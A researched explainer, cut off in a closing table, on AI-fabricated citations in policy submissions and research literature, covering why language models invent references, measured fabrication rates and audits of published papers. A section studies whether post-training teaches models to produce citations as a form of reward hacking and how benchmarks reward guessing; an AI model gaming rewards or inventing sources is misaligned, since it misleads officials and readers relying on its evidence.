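# Machine-Generated Advocacy and Fabricated Evidence in Policy Debates

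## What is fabricated evidence, and how does it enter a policy debate?

Fabricated evidence is fake material offered in support of a claim, such as a study nobody carried out, a court case nobody brought, or a letter from a supporter who does not exist. Governments had to deal with it long before computers. After chatbots that write fluent prose came into general use in late 2022, invented sources also began to appear as a by-product of ordinary drafting, often without the author noticing. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) counts three official publications between May 2025 and April 2026 that relied in part on non-existent research. They came from a European cybersecurity agency, the South African government (a draft national AI policy) and the White House.

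The tool at issue is a language model, an AI system trained to produce text by predicting what comes next. The software splits text into short pieces, often parts of words, and assigns a probability to each piece that could follow the text so far. It picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process can easily produce a plausible reference, because references have a rigid form made up of surnames, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers. A model can fill every slot with something probable, but nothing in the basic process checks whether the whole reference exists. Hallucination is the usual name for false content that a language model presents as fact, and invented references are one kind. Many current products are search-augmented, meaning they look up web pages or documents before they answer. This helps, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference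 Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that such systems still invented between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses they gave.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) manually inspected references that could not be traced and describes why they look like expert work. Some paired a respected journal or conference with a title it had never published. Others combined surnames common in the field into author teams that had never written such a paper, or closely paraphrased the titles of real articles. Some carried a correctly formatted DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article, that matched no article. Each element looks plausible by itself, so the errors appear only when the elements are checked together. Specialists may even be easier to fool, since they recognize the names and journals.

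People also accept such text because of its footnotes. A brief with forty footnotes used to take a long time to write, so a busy official could reasonably take them as a sign that somebody had spent time reading the literature. A language model can produce the same footnotes in seconds, so they are now weak evidence of the work behind a brief.

### Four kinds of fabrication

Suppose a city council invites views on a plan to lower its speed limit. The examples in this table are inventions.

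| Kind | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation: the work, case or web page does not exist | A brief cites "Oduya and Pratley, 2021" on pedestrian deaths. Nobody wrote such an article. | An existence check: a search for the work in catalogs and databases |
| Misattributed citation: the work is real, but its authors, title, journal or date are wrong | The brief credits a real article on crash injuries to the wrong team and dates it six years late. | A comparison with the publisher's record |
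| Unsupported citation: the work is real, but does not say what the author cites it for | The brief cites a real article for "a 40 percent fall in deaths". The article measured only average speeds. | A support check: somebody reads the article |
| Invented person or supporter | A letter in favor bears the signature of "Dr. Colin Pratley, trauma surgeon". No such surgeon exists. | An attempt to reach the person, or a search of a professional register |

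Researchers who study references make similar distinctions. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a proposal for checking computing dissertations, ranks fabrications on three levels by how serious and how hard to detect they are. The middle level mixes real details with false ones. The highest level is a citation whose details are all correct but whose source does not support the claim. That ranking makes sense for policy work too. A clerk with a search engine can often expose a non-existent article in a few minutes, but finding out that a real source does not support a claim requires reading it. A misattributed citation is usually the least harmful, since a patient reader can still find the work and the argument may stand. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that invent references, models that misstate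 a real paper's details, and models that decline to answer, because each calls for a different amount of checking.

Different kinds of false citation can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes how Ansari (2026) classified by hand 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Ansari classed 66 as total inventions and 27 as partly corrupted, and found that all 100 combined more than one fault. A citation whose title closely paraphrases that of a real article could be a bad copy or an invention, and it is impossible to tell which from the citation alone. Because the sample included only fabricated references, it also cannot show how often authors cite real papers for claims that are not in them.

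Invented people are a separate category of fabricated evidence because the falsehood is about who is speaking. *Fake parliament clips stir up concern over contentious policies* (Summers, September 2026) examined AI-generated Facebook videos of nonexistent Australian politicians asking contentious questions in parliament. In a related abuse, submissions to Australian inquiries credited real academics with studies that do not exist, according to AInauten's *‘Scary’: how misinformation and AI hallucinations are infiltrating Australia’s parliament*, a summary of a Guardian analysis.

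"Fabricated" describes the product here and implies nothing about motive. In university misconduct rules the word usually carries an accusation.

### Authorship and truth

Arguments about AI in public consultations often confuse who or what wrote a text with whether its evidence is true. Machine-generated advocacy is text written wholly or largely by a language model and used to influence a public decision. It can be entirely accurate. A tenants' association with no policy staff might ask a model for a draft, check every source, correct the mistakes and file a sound submission.

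Human writers also misreport their sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies in which reviewers had compared about 32,000 statements in medical texts with the sources cited for them. The texts dated from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT. The review found that 16.9 percent of the statements misreported the source in some way. In 8.0 percent the error was major, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major error was a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mentioned the condition. The review found no improvement over the four decades. Results varied widely between studies, and few studies covered grey literature,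 which includes most policy papers, so these rates can't be applied directly to policy debates. They do show that unsupported citations were common in careful, peer-reviewed writing before language models could have caused them.

Another reason signs of machine writing are a poor proxy for falsehood is that they are now nearly everywhere. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed traces of language model assistance. If that is even roughly right, a test for machine involvement would flag most sound papers along with the unsound ones.

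Evidence can also be shown to be false when it is unclear whether a machine produced it. AInauten's *Report supporting Australia’s teen social media ban appears to contain AI hallucinations*, again summarizing the Guardian, describes a report on age-checking technology for the ban. One section linked to academic articles that do not exist. Its writers admitted that they had used ChatGPT in editing, but denied that it had caused the faulty references.

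Authorship still matters when the author's identity is part of the evidence. A thousand letters matter because a thousand people cared enough to write them, and a specialist's opinion matters because the specialist formed it.

### The routes into a decision

A public comment is a statement that a person or group submits when an authority invites views on a proposal. In the United States, an agency that proposes a regulation must usually invite comments and answer the significant points in them. Officials therefore read comments for their arguments, and they generally have no duty to check the sources cited. Commenters can often file without proving who they are. A false reference is most likely to be discovered if the agency wants to rely on it or if a rival commenter has reason to attack it.

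Legislatures take evidence as written submissions and witness statements, which staff process, sometimes in large numbers and against a deadline. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that the Australian parliament had to withdraw a submission from its website after AI-generated falsehoods about a third party came to light. Senator Richard Colbeck described the episode to colleagues and asked whether committee secretariats have the capacity to check what they receive. Once published, a submission has a parliamentary web address and looks like part of the official record. According to AInauten, some committee reports have already cited submissions consisting mostly of apparently invented sources. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) includes a warning that parliamentarians may end up making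 decisions based on evidence that does not exist.

Expert declarations are written statements by specialists, usually made under oath or penalty of perjury, for a court or agency proceeding. They matter to policy when somebody challenges a law or regulation. The opposing side has a motive to check them because it gains by discrediting the expert, and a judge can exclude the testimony. How thoroughly the opposing side can check depends on its time and money.

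When a government department commissions a report from a consulting firm, the firm is supposed to check the quality of its own work. The department may lack the expertise to do so, which is often why it hired a consultant. In Australia, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers after AI-generated errors were found in a report costing A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

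Think tanks, the research and advocacy institutes that write for policymakers, mostly rely on their own editors to review their work. Outside peer review is optional, and its use varies among them. Press coverage is often the last step in the chain. A reporter covering a new study may call its author or an outside expert but seldom has time to check its references. The published story usually leaves out the footnotes, so readers, including officials, get the finding without the reference they would need to check it.

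At each of these points, people tend to assume that somebody earlier checked the evidence. An invented study in a submission can pass into a committee report and from there into a newspaper. A later author can then cite the committee report, and because the report is real, the citation will pass a check that its source exists. A mild version of this habit occurs in medicine, where Baethge and Jergas found that 5.3 percent of the statements they pooled cited a work that only reported somebody else's finding.

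### What policy documents cite

How much such a chain matters depends on how scholarship normally reaches government, which several large studies have measured. Most of them use Overton, a commercial index of documents written by or for policymakers.

Most policy documents cite no research. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million policy documents and found at least one scholarly reference in 7.7 percent. The share was 4.7 percent for government documents, 20.9 percent for documents from intergovernmental organizations and 31.0 percent for think-tank papers. Documents on health and the economy cited research most often, and those on law cited it least.

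Governments that cite sources often cite each other. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, examined only government documents with at least one reference, about 1.2 million of them. Of these, 52 percent cited only policy sources, 24 percent cited only scholarship and 24 percent cited both. Government agencies had written 80 percent of the policy sources. Poorer countries relied heavily on foreign sources. In documents from African governments, for example, only 13.2 percent of policy references were to national sources. A mistake in a widely read report from a rich country can therefore spread to other countries' policy documents.

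Think tanks supply a small share of the policy documents that American government bodies cite, but a large share of those that cite research themselves. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) divides some 81,000 of these documents by whether they cite research. Think tanks were the most frequent source of the documents that did, especially among those cited in Congress, while most of the rest came from other government bodies. Much of the science that reaches American lawmakers has thus passed through an intermediary, and a lawmaker who reads the summary may never see the underlying reference. Congressional committees also more readily cite think tanks that share the majority party's leanings, and sympathetic readers are probably less inclined to check the references.

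It is less clear how the use of science in policy documents has changed over time. In April 2025 Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, estimated that the share of American policy documents citing science rose from under 20 percent in 1995 to over 35 percent in 2020. Murat and colleagues found scholarly references less common in recent documents than in older ones. These results can both be true because the studies drew on different documents. The American study covered congressional committee papers, including witness statements, and publications from ideological think tanks, while the worldwide index has added a growing number of routine government documents that rarely cite anything.

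Furnas and colleagues also show how far evidence can mislead without being fabricated. They compared two papers on the minimum wage, one from a left-of-center institute and one from a right-of-center one. The first cited research on how gains and losses are distributed across the population, while the second cited almost exclusively research on employment. The two papers cited 62 studies between them but had only one in common. Someone who reads only one such paper sees only part of the evidence, even if every reference is genuine.

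All these studies count formal references, which a report can include without relying on them. They would also ordinarily miss invented references. Overton finds scholarly references by matching them against Crossref, a registry of published works, and Murat and colleagues kept only those that also appeared in at least one of four academic databases. An invented article would ordinarily match nothing, so a report with an entirely fictitious bibliography would appear in the statistics as one that cites no research.

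### Carelessness, indifference and deceit

The footnote citing "Oduya and Pratley, 2021" would look the same whether the brief's author was careless, indifferent to the truth or deliberately deceptive. A careless author may have asked a chatbot for sources, believed the answer and never checked it. An indifferent author may have suspected that some references were false and not minded, so long as the brief looked solid. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes this indifference from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A deceptive author would have known that the article did not exist and wanted the council to believe in it.

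One-sidedness does not help much in telling deliberate fabrication from accidental fabrication. Every invented study in a brief can favor the same conclusion without anyone intending to deceive, because if somebody asks a language model for evidence that lower speed limits save lives, the studies it invents will support that claim. Inventing a person takes more effort than inventing a footnote, which suggests purpose, but the purpose may not be to influence policy. Whoever posted the fake parliamentary clips in Australia may have wanted clicks more than any change in the law.

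If anything settles an author's intent, it is usually evidence from outside the document, such as drafts, chat logs, earlier warnings, or the author's response when someone points out the error. Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that the accounting professor James Guthrie wrote to the Senate admitting that his group's submission contained false allegations about large consulting firms that had come from Google's Bard chatbot. The group apologized without reservation. Without that letter, readers of the submission could not have been sure whether the false allegations were careless or malicious.

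## Why do language models invent sources, and how often?

A user who asks for sources in good faith can still receive invented ones. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing technique. The model cited an article that did not exist, with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Niimi traced two of the surnames to one real publication, the opening of the title to another and the journal's name to a third. The rest of the title and the numbers were fictitious.

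### From sparse memory to a finished reference

A language model builds a reference one likely piece at a time, and each piece affects what is likely to come next. The surnames make certain titles likely, and the title narrows the choice of journals. If a paper appeared often in the training text, its true co-authors, title and journal are by far the most likely continuation at each step, so the reference comes out right. If the paper appeared rarely, many continuations are about equally likely, and the model can combine one paper's authors with another paper's title in a correctly formatted reference.

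Niimi tested how often a paper must appear in training text for a model to cite it correctly. GPT-4.1 supplied 100 references on twenty computer science topics, and Niimi checked each by hand. Only 15 were fully correct, while 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough guide to how often its details appear in training text. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), so each tenfold increase in citations brought a similar gain. Accuracy began to rise at about 90 citations and leveled off near 1,200, where the model reproduced records almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at far lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers. These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and 100 references, but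 they suggest that models may often make errors when citing sources for policy work, which often depends on local evaluations and specialist reports that few people cite.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate from the same scarcity. It uses birthdays as an example because no pattern lets anyone work out a birthday from other facts. The paper proves that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fitted closely to that text will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof draws on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts seen only once indicates how much remains unseen, because a collection with many such facts has probably missed many others.

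Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Anyone can use a language model to sort true statements from false ones, by checking whether the model gives a statement a probability above some cut-off. Apart from small correction terms, the two kinds of error are related like this:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

Nobody can sort true birthdays from false ones without having seen them, so the error rate in sorting true statements from false ones is high for rare facts, and the error rate in generating statements must be high too. The argument applies to any model that fits the overall pattern of its training text, whether or not it predicts the next word, and even if that text contains no errors. It covers only the base model, the product of the first stage of training, and a system can escape the limit by answering "I don't know". References also follow more of a pattern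 than birthdays do, so the 20 percent figure does not apply to them. But nobody can work out who wrote an obscure report, or in which year, just from knowing the field, so for those details the model has little more to go on than it has with a birthday.

### Why models answer when they do not know

Developers train a base model further, in a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. This stage could also teach a model to signal uncertainty. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer reliably, or to run a search instead.

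Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They examined ten popular benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On these, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 90 percent confident. At exactly 90 percent, the average gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

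*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives this account partial support. The experiment compared three open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, before and after several stages of post-training. All twelve versions answered 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. Adding a request for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or unsupported citation from 34.18 to 73.70 percent in the post-trained versions, but lowered it from 9.04 to 0.77 percent in the base versions. Base models seldom cite anything, so their lower rates do not show that they are more careful. One of them produced a citation in only 5.3 percent of its answers. Length alone does not explain the rise in the post-trained versions. When the prompt asked them for a longer answer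 without mentioning sources, the rate was 28.4 percentage points lower than with the request for citations.

Naboulsi also built a scoring model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the works existed. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Human raters who never check references might well do the same, which would reward fabrication. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would raise fabrication most sharply for obscure but real works, and it did not. A simpler explanation therefore remains open: post-training may teach models to follow instructions, so a user who asks for two citations gets two. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect. Under either explanation, the wording of a request matters. When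 the prompt added that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 31.9 percent of answers contained any citation, compared with 67.7 percent for the plain question.

### How often models invent references from memory

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. Linardon and colleagues (2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, on mental health. It invented 6 percent of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the gap between topics is what we would expect if models invent more references on subjects where they remember less of the literature.

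*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) summarizes both studies and adds a much larger one. Ten commercial models produced 69,557 citations in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and a program checked each one against three scholarly databases. The share classed as invented ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. By field, it ranged from 26.6 percent in AI to 50.1 percent in structural engineering.

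These rates are probably too high. The program scored each citation out of 100 for its resemblance to a database record and counted everything below 80 as invented. Naser then had another language model, with web search, look up a sample. It found that 71 of 75 citations with scores from 65 to 79 were real, as were 8 of 75 that the program had classed as hallucinated. The 65-to-79 band held 58.3 percent of everything counted as invented, and many of the citations in it are probably misattributed rather than fabricated. With a cut-off of 65, the pooled rate drops from 41.7 to 17.4 percent, and the rates for the ten models range from 9.3 to 23.8 percent.

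The models Naser tested gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers when nobody had requested any, but the instructions for those answers told the models not to cite papers. Naser concludes from this result that requesting citations causes the fabrication. The result shows that models follow an instruction not to cite, but it doesn't show what they do when somebody simply asks for a policy brief.

Naser also reports that models invented 74.1 percent of references when asked for recent work and 55.0 percent when asked for seminal work. Both figures are above the pooled rate of 41.7 percent, so they can't be a breakdown of the same set of citations. The pooled rate appears to include a separate exercise in which models picked papers from supplied lists of real ones, which would lower the average. Naser does not state which set of references the two higher percentages were calculated from, so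 the exact rates are hard to use. The finding that models invent more references for recent work is more trustworthy, because it held for all ten models.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models across 40 fields of computer science and found the same tendency. The share of invented references rose from 27.61 percent for works dated 2000 to 98.75 percent for works dated 2025, a year the models' training text barely covered. Rates by model ranged from 14.23 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. False alarms explain little of this, because manual checks upheld the software's rejection of 392 out of 400 citations.

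The choice of models only partly explains why this range differs from Naser's. Xu and colleagues demanded fixed batches of 10, 20 or 30 references, so a model that could produce only five real ones still had to fill the remaining places. Naser asked for at least eight and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. Xu and colleagues compared titles alone, while Naser's score also included authors and year. Subject also affects the rate, which in the computer science test averaged 28.80 percent in computational linguistics and 80.19 percent in digital libraries. Grok 4 invented every reference it gave on artificial intelligence, mostly by combining parts of the example papers in the prompt.

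The two models tested in both studies, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, had different fabrication rates in each. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14.23 percent of its references, while Naser found 28.9 percent. For Llama 4 Maverick, Naser's figure was the lower one, at 33.5 percent compared with 45.84 percent. A fabrication rate depends on the model, the request and the rule for checking references, and changing any of these can double or halve it.

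Nearly all of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and Naser left out the largest ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* covers models released up to May 2026. Each model had to supply one missing reference in a biomedical passage without searching the web. Overall, the models invented a reference 55.4 percent of the time, and the five released in 2026 did so 35.3 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, partly because it declined 52.1 percent of the requests. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21.3 percent of the time. Of the 69 passages, 50 had been published with a fabricated reference. The models rarely reproduced it and generally made up a different one, as one would expect if they assemble each reference from scratch.

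*Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports an error rate of a similar order of magnitude for GPT-5.1, a strong model of late 2025. Six models filled 63,944 gaps in scientific text with references, and 70.5 percent of GPT-5.1's references matched a database. Of 100 unmatched titles checked, 79 were invented or wrongly worded, which implies that about 23 percent of GPT-5.1's references had one of those faults.

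None of these tests of scholarly references includes the leading models of December 2026. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests some of them on Thai law. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 cited one non-existent provision in 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one in 3,692. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9 percent of the provisions it cited. Citing a real provision is easier than citing a real research paper, because a country has a limited number of laws, legal texts cite the important ones repeatedly, and a wrong section number often still points to a section that exists. The best models therefore rarely invent sources on well-documented subjects. The test does not measure how they do on obscure studies, and the person drafting a submission may be using a weaker model.

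### What search changes

A search-augmented model sends a query to a search engine and adds the titles, addresses and extracts it gets back to the text it answers from. It can then copy the address of a real source, which is easier than recalling one. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose papers from supplied records, and in the first round at most 1.2 percent of any model's citations fell outside those records. With search, the 13 proprietary models in the Thai test cited few or no nonexistent provisions.

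The model still generates each address piece by piece unless the surrounding software enforces copying, so it can alter an address or produce one from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 94.7 percent of the addresses ChatGPT cited (159,580 of 168,510) came from its search results. The rest did not appear in the recorded results but may still be real, since a model can reproduce a real address from memory. Models may also skip the search. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of mental health questions, gpt-5.4-mini searched in only 50.3 percent of requests although the tool was available. When it did not search, it answered at length and cited nothing.

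*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* provides the most direct measure of how often models with search invent web addresses. It tested ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all older than the current models, and found that 3 to 13 percent of addresses had apparently never existed, depending on the system. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches by themselves and write a long report with references. The combined rate was 10.7 percent for the agents and 4.8 percent for the eight ordinary search-augmented models. Google's agent accounts for most of that difference, because it had a rate of 13.3 percent and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than six of the eight ordinary models. Google's agent gave about 113 addresses per question,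 so an average report would have contained about 15 false ones.

For these figures, the researchers inferred that an address was invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, held no copy of it. But the archive also lacks copies of many real pages because it never visited them. New pages and documents deep inside a government website are likely examples. The researchers call their rates lower bounds, yet concede that gaps in the archive inflate them. Other errors lower the rates. For example, an invented address can appear live if the website returns a general page for every unknown address.

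One pattern suggests that most of the verdicts are right. Four OpenAI models produced about 109 dead addresses between them, and the archive had no copy of any. If these had been real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have had copies of some, as it did for about 60 percent of the dead addresses from the two Claude models. A missing copy does not prove that a particular address was invented, but it is a reason to look further.

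Search helps less with the details of a reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for complete references, with search switched on. The models made up only 1.8 percent of the fields, such as the year or the page numbers. But they got every field right in only 50.9 percent of the references, and the errors were often omissions. Field accuracy fell from 92.7 percent for famous papers to 65.0 percent for recent ones, which Rao and Callison-Burch take as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. Because every request named a real paper, the test cannot show how often models invent whole works.

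Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from search. But they tested search together with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, so the effect of search alone is unclear.

### The risk in a list of twenty

Even when a model rarely invents references, the chance that a bibliography contains an invented one grows with its length. If each reference has the same probability *p* of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that a list of *n* references contains at least one invented reference is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

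| Rate per reference | At least one in 20 | At least one in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% (Naser's lowest rate, without search) | 91% | 99% |
| 3% (the lowest rate for web addresses, with search) | 46% | 70% |
| 0.5% (a hypothetical better system) | 10% | 18% |

Invented references probably don't occur independently, because they cluster in obscure subjects. A brief on a neglected topic may contain several, while one on a famous topic may contain none. For the same overall rate, clustering lowers the chance that a given list contains any invented references, but the average number stays the same, at about 2.3 per twenty references in the first row. Clustering also gives a reader who finds one invented reference more reason to suspect the rest of the list.

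## How many invented sources have entered the research literature?

Authors who check a model's references before publishing can remove the invented ones, so the rates in model tests do not show how many reach print. Invented references can get through even when an author starts from real sources. 李 and 梅 report in *谁的锅？* (2026) that the American journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the aging brain in July 2026. The commentary's two authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify articles in the main index of biomedical research, and asked for formatted references. They did not check the output, and most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases.

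### Subtracting the ordinary error rate

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of its four collections are preprint archives, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the team checked a random tenth of its recent papers.

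Software extracted the title of each cited work and looked for a close match in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1 percent of references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent, and extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54 percent. The team searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

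Many of the references that still had no match were probably genuine. Some had garbled titles, and others cited works that the databases do not cover. But the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers treated that earlier level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess:

estimated rate of invention = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before 2023

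For example, if 1.0 percent of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4 percent had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4 percent. The method estimates the total without identifying which references are invented. The results for August 2025 were as follows.

| Collection | Estimated share of references invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
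| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for 2025, assuming that the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose papers had mostly passed peer review. SSRN, which covers the subjects closest to policy, has the highest rate.

The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors stayed constant. If authors in 2025 cited more works that were too new or obscure for the indexes, some of the excess would be real papers. The researchers report that alternative versions of the analysis gave similar results. They also found more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held across individual papers. Other features of the method lower the estimate. It accepts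 any reference with a real title, even if the listed authors are false. It also accepts any title that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, so an invented reference that other authors have already copied can count as real.

Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors each missing an error or two than a few authors submitting wholly fake bibliographies. The problem was worse in papers by small teams and by people with few earlier publications.

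### A stricter count in medicine

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues instead classified individual references, in an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, they found an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

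*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes a check of about 97.1 million references that carried a DOI or a PubMed ID. The team compared each reference with the record belonging to that number. If the two disagreed, they searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed the reference as fabricated if none of these had it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate was about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, then climbed steeply from mid-2024 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Some delay after the release of ChatGPT would be expected, since a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication.

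This count almost certainly misses many invented references. The team left out more than 28 million references that they could not check through an identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit would mainly catch those to which a model, an author or a publisher's software had attached another work's identifier. Practical Neurology notes that the team tested how often a flagged reference was really fake, but not how many fakes they had missed. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the system was 91 percent accurate. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the published description lacked considerable detail about the methods.

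The audit did not establish who or what had invented the references. Some cases suggest paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers for sale. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained a total of 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. But 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz thinks many of these are honest mistakes. He has said that he began the project after making one himself. A chatbot he was using to polish an article had inserted a false reference, and he missed it in his own checks before the journal's editor queried it.

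Review articles, which summarize the research on a question, had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews are also the most likely to affect policy, because the committees that write clinical guidelines rely on them. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the papers with invented references.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gave a passing mention the same weight as a reference on which a paper's conclusion depends. He regards real citations that are inaccurate or biased as the bigger problem. Older evidence supports the view that they are more common. Baethge and Jergas found a major error rate of 8.0 percent, far higher than any rate these audits report for invented references.

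### Computer science conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their main work in conference proceedings. Xu and colleagues collected 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references because it found no close match for the title in any database. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. Of the flagged references, 1,301 were real works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The assistants could not trace 603 of the remaining 739, and the other 136 were real works with wrong details.

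These 739 faulty references appeared in 1.07 percent of the papers. The yearly share stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 percent from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. Subtracting the earlier average of 0.89 percent, as Zhao and colleagues did with their baseline, leaves an increase of about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 105 of the 14,607 papers from 2025. The earlier rate would account for more than half of the affected papers that year.

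Other counts cover single conferences or fields:

- **NeurIPS 2025.** GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, puts the number of papers at 53, about 1 percent of those accepted. Three to five expert reviewers had read each one.
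- **ACL and its sister conferences.** Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. They found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28 to 2.59 percent. For ACL 2026, Badalova and Mayr report that the organizers' final check found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.
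- **SIGCSE.** Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, looked at papers on computing education published since 2021. They confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Why the counts differ

| Audit | Field | What counts | Treatment of ordinary error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
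| Zhao and colleagues | Many | Title has no match | Subtracts the pre-2023 rate | 0.21–1.91% of references, August 2025 |
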